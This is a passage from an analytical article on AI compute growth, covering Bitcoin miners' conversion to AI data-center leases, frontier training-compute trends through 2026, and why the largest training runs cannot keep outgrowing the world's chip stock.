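The rest of the site usually needs rebuilding. Bitcoin machines run in simple sheds with large fans, and an outage costs the owner only some income. AI servers need liquid cooling, backup power and fast networks. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that became CoreWeave's landlord, spent $985 million on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times its revenue from hosting customers' servers, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

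Three of the largest contracts show what tenants will pay. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* details Riot's lease, and EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* details Hut 8's lease, signed on December 1, 2026.

| Landlord | Tenant | Power (MW) | Term (years) | Value | Average per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 | 12 | $10.2 billion | $1.4 million |
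| Riot | An AI developer | 191 | 20 | $9.1 billion | $2.4 million |
| Hut 8 | An AI developer | 200 | 18 | $7.2 billion | $2.0 million |

The last column is only a rough comparison. Riot's megawatts are for computing equipment alone, while Hut 8's are the site's utility capacity.

Signing a lease is much quicker than delivering the building. Core Scientific had supplied power to about 350 megawatts of CoreWeave's capacity by early 2026, but Core Scientific (2026) lists only 225 megawatts as earning rent in the first quarter. Rent-earning capacity reached 395 megawatts in the second quarter and 485 by the end of September, out of about 1,100 that customers had leased. Cipher Digital, another former Bitcoin specialist, recorded its first revenue from such leases only in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes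 Shape* (2026).

Current rents are not much higher than mining income. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) estimated a median of about $175 per megawatt-hour for hosting AI servers, against $179 for mining with the newest Bitcoin machine and $113 with an older one. But a tenant commits for a decade or more and often pays for the electricity as well, while a miner's income changes every day. Renting out computing power brings in far more, about $941 per megawatt-hour, because the customer also pays for the GPUs.

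The publicly traded Bitcoin miners that TheEnergyMag follows cut their hash rate by an estimated 15% in the first half of 2026 and redirected much of the electricity that freed up to AI. The hash rate of the whole Bitcoin network fell by 10% over the same period.

### How much of the stock's growth mining explains

Mining explains very little of the growth in AI compute when measured by its share of the chips. If all of CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs had been H100s, they would have made up about 6% of the installed Nvidia stock at the end of 2024. The stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a rate that adds 6% in less than a month. Even the 6% figure overstates CoreWeave's effect, because Nvidia was selling every chip it could make and other companies would have bought CoreWeave's share.

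Power gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. CoreWeave reported more than 850 megawatts of active power in its report for that year, which is about 3%. The 485 megawatts for which Core Scientific was charging rent nine months later would be 1.6%. (The two shouldn't be added together, since CoreWeave rents much of its space from Core Scientific.)

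Former mining sites will matter more as the leased capacity comes into use, but total AI capacity is growing too. Core Scientific's leases and the new ones at Riot and Hut 8 add up to about 1.5 gigawatts. If all former mining sites together supply 5 gigawatts to AI by the end of 2027, they will hold at most about 6% of AI capacity, assuming that builders add 50 gigawatts of data-center capacity that year, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, and that most of it is for AI. Counting the capacity added in 2026 would lower that share.

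A better argument for mining's importance is that its share of total capacity understates the value of a ready site during a power shortage. If chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, a converted mine puts them to work a year or two earlier than a new site would. This is a good reason for a developer to pay a miner's rent. But it only brings a few percent of the world's capacity online earlier, which can raise growth in one year but can't sustain it.

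Mining may also have helped indirectly, by giving Nvidia money to spend on research before AI did. The amount is unknown, because Nvidia did not separate most of its sales to miners from those to gamers. As a rough ceiling, Hut 8 paid $30 million in 2021 for GPUs that made 1.6 trillion guesses a second, and at that price Ethereum's whole mining fleet would have cost $20 billion. That money was spread over several years, and Nvidia shared it with AMD and retailers. It was still large compared with Nvidia's data-center revenue, which was $15 billion in fiscal 2023. By fiscal 2026, Nvidia's data-center business was taking in $20 billion about every five weeks.

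## How the largest training runs have outgrown the stock

The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, while the stock of chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.5 a year. Completing the largest training run in 100 days would have taken about 0.15% of Nvidia's installed chips in 2020 and about 4% in 2024, so the share roughly doubled every year. For the largest known run of 2026, the share was only about 2.4%.

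### The growth of training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI measured its growth up to May 2024 for several groups of models.

| Models | From | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable | February 2022 | 4.4 | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Frontier | 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier | 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
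| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Frontier language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |

A model is notable if researchers cite it heavily, it set a record on a recognized benchmark, it has historical importance or many people use it. A frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that researchers had until then been running small experiments on hardware that could support much bigger ones, and that beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. The estimate of 4.2 times a year since 2018 leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that spent most of its compute simulating games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3 times a year because they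 raise the starting point.

Language models' growth rate of 9.5 times a year reflects how little compute they used in 2017, before they caught up with the rest of the field around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a similar comparison, a 50-million-fold increase from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is about 9 times a year, mostly because GPT-1 used so little compute.

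Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, still estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6. At a factor of 5, training compute doubles every 5.2 months.

### How reliable the estimates are

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the calculation is simple:

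training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Processing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Leading developers now rarely publish either number. In its list of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI labels its estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative. It inferred the training compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it concluded only that training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

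Inferring compute from performance is risky because a model can also improve through better training methods. If those methods improve faster than Epoch AI assumes, it will increasingly overestimate compute and so overstate the growth rate. The dataset also covers only publicly announced models, so it misses runs that developers abandoned or kept for internal use. In May 2026, Epoch acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

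### Whether the trend has held in 2026

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The only larger run with a published estimate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Parekh reports a New York Times figure of nearly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about twice as much as Grok 4. According to 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), it was OpenAI's largest training project so far and the first in which the company pretrained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs.

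The two figures fit together. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Blackwells, which can each do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16 bits. At 35% utilization, 100,000 of them would need 132 days for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 66 days at 8 bits. (The article also calls them 100,000 server racks, which can't be right. At 72 chips each, those racks would hold nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold in the world by the end of 2025.)

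In 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates by starting from GPT-3 and predicting the size of later models. The next table adds the two newer runs to that test.

| Model | Release | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
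| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 are all within the predicted range, with GPT-4 in the middle and the other two closer to the lower end. Astra used just over half the compute of the lower prediction. Training compute grew by an average factor of about 3.6 a year from GPT-3 to Astra, but only 1.8 a year from Grok 4 to Astra.

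This looks like a slowdown, but one undisclosed run could overturn that conclusion. If another developer trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026, the record would still be growing about fourfold a year. The trend held until mid-2025, and the little evidence since then suggests slower growth.

There are also reasons developers might have held back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model without being clearly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI says that companies are putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find the best training methods. That compute could otherwise go to a larger final run.

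### The share of the stock that one run needs

To compare a training run with the stock, suppose that every installed Nvidia chip worked on it for 100 days at 35% utilization. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

share = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s of the stock × 0.35 × 8,640,000)

In early 2020, the world's stock of AI compute was 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, which could have done 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 0.15% of that.

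| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Date of the stock | Nvidia stock (FLOP/s) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Early 2020 | 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.15% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Third quarter of 2022 | 7.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | End of 2024 | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Early 2026 | 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.4% |

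The first three stock figures come from Epoch AI's series based on known clusters. The last is the about 14 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which would be running by the end of March 2026.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the share rose 28-fold in 4.75 years, or 2.0 times a year. The two growth rates give the same result:

growth factor of the share = growth factor of training compute ÷ growth factor of the stock

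Over those years, training compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year and the Nvidia stock by 2.4. The published trends are 4 to 5 for training and 2.3 for the stock, which means the largest runs' share of the stock grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 a year. If the stock grows by 2.5 a year instead, the range is 1.6 to 2.0. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster rate of 3.3 for all major chipmakers, which would lower the range to 1.2 to 1.5, but that rate measures sales over a shorter period.

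A share of 4.2% doesn't mean that xAI used 4.2% of Nvidia's chips. For the same amount of computation, a 200-day run needs half as many chips as a 100-day run. Higher utilization or 8-bit arithmetic would also lower the shares. These factors affect the growth of the share only if they change from one run to the next.

The shares are smaller if other companies' chips are counted along with Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's sales data, those companies supplied about a third of the capacity sold by the end of 2024, which would lower Grok 4's share to just under 3%. If Google's TPUs alone had as much computing power as Nvidia's chips, which Epoch considers possible, Grok 4's share would be about 2%. Astra's share would be 1.7% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that all companies had sold by the end of 2025.

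The apparent fall from Grok 4 to Astra depends on when the runs took place. By the end of March 2025, the Nvidia stock was about 30% larger than at the end of 2024, and Grok 4 would have needed 3.3% of it. If Astra's training is compared with the stock at the end of 2025, its share is 3.0%. The share may therefore have been nearly flat, but it did not keep doubling unless someone else trained a much larger model. Continued doubling from 4.2% would have brought the share to about 10% by early 2026, which would have required a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

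### How runs could grow faster than the stock

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training runs can grow faster than total computing power only by using a larger fraction of it. Developers increased that fraction by raising their budgets, gathering more chips in one place and running them for longer.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* splits the growth of training compute since 2018 into two factors:

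4.2 = 3.0 (faster machines) × 1.4 (longer runs)

The 3.0 is the factor by which the leading company-owned machines got faster each year, measured at the fastest number format each chip supports. On a logarithmic scale, faster machines account for 77% of the growth in training compute and longer runs for 23%. Among the leading machines of all owners, measured at 16 bits, more chips and better chips contributed about equally to the growth in speed. If the same is true of the company-owned machines, each accounts for about 38% of the growth in training compute.

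Epoch AI attributes a larger share of the growth since 2018, about a third, to longer runs. But it also estimates that training time has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020 (interval 1.3 to 1.5), which accounts for only 21% to 23% of growth in training compute of 4.2 to 5 times a year. The shares may differ because the estimates cover different periods or sets of models.

Longer runs matter more for the gap between training and the stock. Better chips can't explain much of that gap, because they speed up the stock too. Dividing both sides of the split by the stock's growth of 2.3 gives:

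4.2 ÷ 2.3 = (3.0 ÷ 2.3) × 1.4, or 1.8 = 1.3 × 1.4

By this calculation, longer runs accounted for 56% of the growth in the share, and the rest came from leading machines growing faster than the stock. The proportion rises to about 70% if the stock is also counted at 8 bits where chips support it, which raises the stock's growth to 2.6 times a year. Developers can't keep lengthening runs by 1.4 times a year for long, because a one-month run would grow to more than five months in five years.

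#### More chips in one place

Training on many chips requires fast links between them, so the largest single machine usually limits the size of a run. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to early 2025, the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest runs required.

Grok 4's training run used up most of that margin. xAI's Colossus, the leading machine of March 2025, had a peak speed of 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the run would have taken 83 days on the whole machine at 35% utilization. Astra left a much wider margin, since its 100,000 Blackwells equal about 250,000 H100s and Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, at the equivalent of 1.5 million.

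Data centers are also getting larger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete over 20 such runs a month in December 2025, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. That is growth of about 3.2 times a year, so a lack of large sites is unlikely to explain why Astra was only twice the size of Grok 4.

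#### Larger budgets

As with chip sales, the same growth can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar.

Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5 times a year. With training compute growing 5 times a year, this implies that compute per dollar grows 1.43 times a year (5 ÷ 3.5), within the 1.35 to 1.49 that Epoch measures for AI chips. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for 78% of the growth in training compute.

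An older estimate, still listed in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, is that spending on the largest models grows 2.4 times a year, with about half going to GPUs and the rest to other hardware and energy. In this estimate, a run's cost depends on how much of the cluster's life it uses, so a longer run costs more even on the same machine. This is why training costs rose faster than the hardware cost of the leading machines, which grew 1.9 times a year.

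Spending on chips has to grow only about 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year for the stock to grow 2.5-fold. Spending on the largest run has grown about twice as fast, which again means that the run's share doubles every year.

#### The developer's own share

A developer can also enlarge its biggest run by acquiring a larger part of the world's chips or by devoting more of its own chips to one model:

run's share of the world's chips = developer's share × part of the developer's chips used for the run

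Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock only tripled in 2025.

But Astra's chips were about 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the rest were available for experiments, other models and users. OpenAI could therefore train a much larger model without acquiring more chips, though it would have fewer left for everything else. By contrast, a 100-day run of Grok 4's size would have taken 83% of Colossus.

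PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next model. If OpenAI used all of them for one run, with the same chips as Astra's run and for the same length of time, that run would take about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, four times as much as Astra's. If it came a year after Astra and the stock of Nvidia compute had grown 2.5-fold by then, it would use 3.8% of that stock, still slightly below Grok 4's share.

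## Why training runs cannot outgrow the stock forever

A training run occupies some of the world's AI chips for some of the time, so it can outgrow the stock only by using more of the chips or more of the time. Both have limits:

1. The compute of a training run equals the stock's peak FLOP/s × the share of the stock it uses × utilization × its duration in seconds.
2. The share cannot exceed 100%.
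3. Utilization cannot exceed 100%.
4. Duration cannot keep growing by a constant factor each year.
5. So in the long run, training compute can grow no faster than the stock.

Step 1 is arithmetic, and steps 2 and 3 are true by definition. Step 4 holds even if developers are perfectly patient. Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, once runs reached three years, they would be lengthening by a full year every year, so each new record run would have to start on the same day as the one before it. After that, each would have to start earlier than the one before it.

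Smaller number formats are a partial exception. If the stock is counted in 16-bit operations, a developer who switches to 8-bit training can get up to twice as many operations from the same chips, but this is a one-time gain.

### Early versions and their dates

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* acknowledged that cost would eventually end this growth. But OpenAI thought the absolute limits were still far away, because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. At 11.5-fold a year, going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes five years.

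In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) estimated how long the compute used in the largest AI experiments could keep growing at its current rate. He put the cost of the largest experiment at $10 million, growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost would pass $20 billion, about the research budget of the largest technology companies, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, 1% of US GDP, in five or six. Allowing for cheaper specialized chips, he estimated that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

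Four years later, Lohn and Musser (2022) took the supply of chips into account in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. If the old trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would require all of those chips for three years. A tenfold error in the estimate would move that date by only a year.

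That estimate was far too high. It implies that the chips in place at the end of 2022 could do 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> useful operations a second, more than 50 times what Nvidia's installed chips could have delivered at 35% utilization. Correcting it would make the date less than two years earlier.

Both papers were right that the trend could not last, but their dates did not predict when it would end. Growth in training compute had already slowed to about four times a year around 2018, long before money or chips ran out. Carey's extrapolation reaches 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in the spring of 2022, but the first run of about that size produced GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3 was well below the trend line and suggested that the slowdown might have begun.

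Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* reran Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months. It estimated that the trend could last another 8, 12 or 18 years from 2022, depending on how fast computing got cheaper, with 8 the most likely. This forecast was wrong in the other direction, because it was too low. It put the largest run of 2025 at 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

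### When the limit would bind

Call the growth factor of training compute divided by that of the stock the gap. If it stays constant, the time left is:

years = ln(maximum share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(gap)

The shares in the table are for a 100-day run at 35% utilization. On that basis, Grok 4 needed about 4% of the installed Nvidia chips. Astra needed 2.4% of the Nvidia chips, which is equivalent to 1.7% of the chips from all companies.

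| Starting share | Gap | Years to 10% | Years to 25% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| 1% | 2 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 4% | 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Counting from early 2026, the largest training runs would reach their maximum share of the stock between mid-2027 and 2037. The date depends most on the gap, which is the yearly growth factor of training compute divided by that of the stock. Doubling the maximum share postpones the date by one year if the gap is 2 and by 1.7 years if it is 1.5. With a gap of 1.2, going from 4% to 25% takes ten years. If growth in training compute has really slowed to 1.8 times a year, its rate between Grok 4 and Astra, the share is shrinking and will never reach the maximum.

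### The share one developer can use

No developer can use close to 100% of the world's stock, because the chips belong to many companies with other uses for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, the total running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install.

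| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

Together they used 38%. If installation takes two quarters, the running stock was only 12 million and their combined share was about half.

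A developer can't put all its compute into one model. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If research compute was split the same way in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute over the year, or under 3% of the world's.

For a few months, a developer can use a larger share than that for one run. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that one developer could hold 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of them for training. For power, it assumed a third of US AI data center capacity and the same 80%, which gives 26% for a single run. The 80% looks too high for a company with around a billion users. If the company needs half its chips to serve them, one run can use at most the other half, and only if all experiments stop. For OpenAI,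 that half was about 5% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, more than three times what Astra used. A developer with 40% of the world's chips could reach 20%.

#### Developers' growing share

OpenAI's capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024. In 2025 it grew 4.5-fold, faster than the world's stock of AI compute, which tripled that year.

Growth probably continued at about fourfold a year in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed compute spending as rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Compute grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year.

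A developer can also take over chips that already exist. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, where xAI has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

In a simple projection by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. At the same growth rates, OpenAI's share alone would rise from 11% to 40% in about four and a half years.

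After that, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the whole industry would have to quadruple its own. With chips giving 30% more compute per dollar each year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach nearly $30 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the world's current economic output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

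### One site or several

Training depends heavily on fast links between chips, so the size of the largest site might limit training runs more tightly than the total stock does. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The entries marked "planned" come from Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
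| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026, planned | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

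Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million by November 2026. In 100 days at 35% utilization, it could do about 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at 16 bits, over four times as much as Astra needed. It held roughly 4% of the world's running AI compute, against about 2% for the largest site at the end of 2024. (The 4% assumes that chip sales in 2026 kept growing 2.5-fold.)

The known plans imply slower growth. The increase from 1.5 million to Hyperion's 3.7 million is about 2.2-fold a year, slower than the growth of the stock, though a company could still announce or finish something bigger before 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* measured individual training systems, from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to the one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas. Their raw speed rose 3.55-fold a year, 1.4 times the rate of a stock growing 2.5-fold a year.

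Developers can also train one model across several sites. Each site processes its own part of a batch of text, and the sites then exchange the resulting adjustments to the model's weights. According to Epoch AI, Google used this method to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-4.5.

The distance between data centers still leaves room for much larger training runs. Epoch AI imagined data centers across the United States connected by an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each exchange needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million exchanges. If the run processed 60 million tokens between exchanges, it could reach 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, 60,000 times Astra's.

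The amount of data that must travel between sites is a tighter constraint. Sending the adjustments for a model with 16 trillion weights through one modern network switch takes about five seconds, which would cap a 300-day run at 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. But operators can install many switches in parallel, and Epoch expects connections by 2030 that could support a run of at least 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. These links would cost little compared with the chips. The developer's whole fleet of chips therefore limits the size of a run, rather than the number in its largest building.

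### How long a run can last

A developer who starts training today is stuck with today's methods and, usually, today's chips. One who waits gets better ones but has less time before the release date. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. Let compute per dollar improve exponentially at a rate *r* per year, and let the run last *L* years before a fixed deadline. A fixed budget then buys an amount of training proportional to:

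*L* × *e*<sup>−*rL*</sup>

This is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ *r*. Hardware improved at a rate of 0.281 in their data, so the best length would be 3.6 years if nothing else changed. Better training methods, which get the same result from less computation, raised the rate to 0.822 and cut the best length to 1.2 years. At that rate, a one-year run does 14% more effective work than a two-year run that costs the same and finishes on the same day.

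Rising budgets are another reason to delay starting a training run, and including them lowered the limit on its length to 6.5 months. The limit was 10.2 months for a developer who can add new chips during the run, because that developer has less to gain by waiting for more money.

A later estimate from Epoch AI uses faster progress, with methods improving 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold:

12 months ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 8.6 months

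The estimated limit on the length of a training run ranges from 6 to 14 months. If run length keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, it will reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

Developers don't really plan this way, as even a defender of the model concedes in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. They mostly weigh how much their AI model is still improving against the attention and customers they would lose by delaying its release. The defender still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as hardware and methods keep improving at their recent pace. Competition probably makes the practical limit shorter. Astra's run would have taken 132 days at 16 bits or 66 at 8 bits, so nothing suggests that the leading developers have already reached the limit.

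Growth in training compute should slow once runs stop getting longer, well before the chips run out. Epoch AI calculated how much compute past frontier models could have used if each had trained for one year. That amount grew 3.2-fold a year, while the models' actual training compute grew 4.8-fold. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, training compute with run length fixed would outgrow it by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 1.9. The 3.2 estimate has an interval of 2.3 to 4.3, so training compute might then not outgrow the stock at all.

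### Utilization, number formats and the headroom left

Utilization has contributed little so far. Among the 22 models with data, Epoch AI found that it rose about 1.1-fold a year, though the uncertainty interval includes no growth. At that rate, going from 35% to 50% would take nearly four years. Utilization may also fall as runs grow, because chips spend more time exchanging data. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI expects this to become a serious obstacle beyond 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 20 times Astra's compute, unless developers can process much more text between weight updates.

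If the gap is 2, halving the number of bits postpones the limit by at most one year. Lohn and Musser wrote in 2022 that lower precision was already approaching its practical limits.

The next table gives estimates of how much larger than Astra a run could be, relative to the stock, if a developer used every option fully. It combines duration and number format because nobody outside OpenAI knows which format Astra used. A run of 8.6 months at 8 bits would be a fourfold gain whether Astra took 132 days at 16 bits or 66 days at 8 bits.

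| Source of growth | Possible gain | Years at a gap of 1.5 | Years at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips, 1.6% to 20% | 12 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Longer run and 8-bit arithmetic | 4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Utilization, 35% to 50% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All together | 69 | 10.4 | 6.1 |

That would postpone the limit to between 2032 and 2036. This estimate is generous because the first row requires a developer to hold 40% of the world's chips and stop all its experiments, and the second requires it to do so for almost nine months. A competitor that kept experimenting would probably overtake it. If the share stops at 5% instead, the headroom shrinks by two years at a gap of 2 and by three and a half years at a gap of 1.5.

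### Whether the stock could speed up

The argument limits training compute only relative to the stock, so training compute could still grow fivefold a year if the stock did. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that demand for compute exceeded what capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year was buying. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that money was unlikely to be the first constraint on leading developers.

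So far, this demand has kept the stock growing without speeding up its growth. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection, according to *The Epoch Brief* of June 1, 2026. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Construction time makes a large acceleration difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Every tenfold increase in a developer's compute therefore adds about a year to the wait. On the existing trend, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the added delays would push it to 2035.

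OpenAI has not slowed down in this way yet. The September 2025 forecast assumed that its spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and its budget then tripled for 2026. The delays would matter more at the next stage, when new factories are needed. Limits on the supply of chips and memory, familiar from 2023, also suggest a slowdown.

Even without an acceleration, there is room for much larger models. In its report on scaling through 2030, Epoch judged that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 200 times Astra's compute, would likely be feasible by then. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about 800 million H100-equivalents will have been sold by the end of 2029, and this run would need around 8% of them for 100 days. That growth depends on spending in the trillions of dollars a year.

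### Whether the limit matters

AI can improve without larger training runs. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and into letting finished models reason for longer.

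Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may let developers get more from each chip, but they don't increase the number of chips. Reinforcement learning is part of training, so its compute counts toward the total. Longer reasoning also uses chips, and chips that are serving users can't be used for training.

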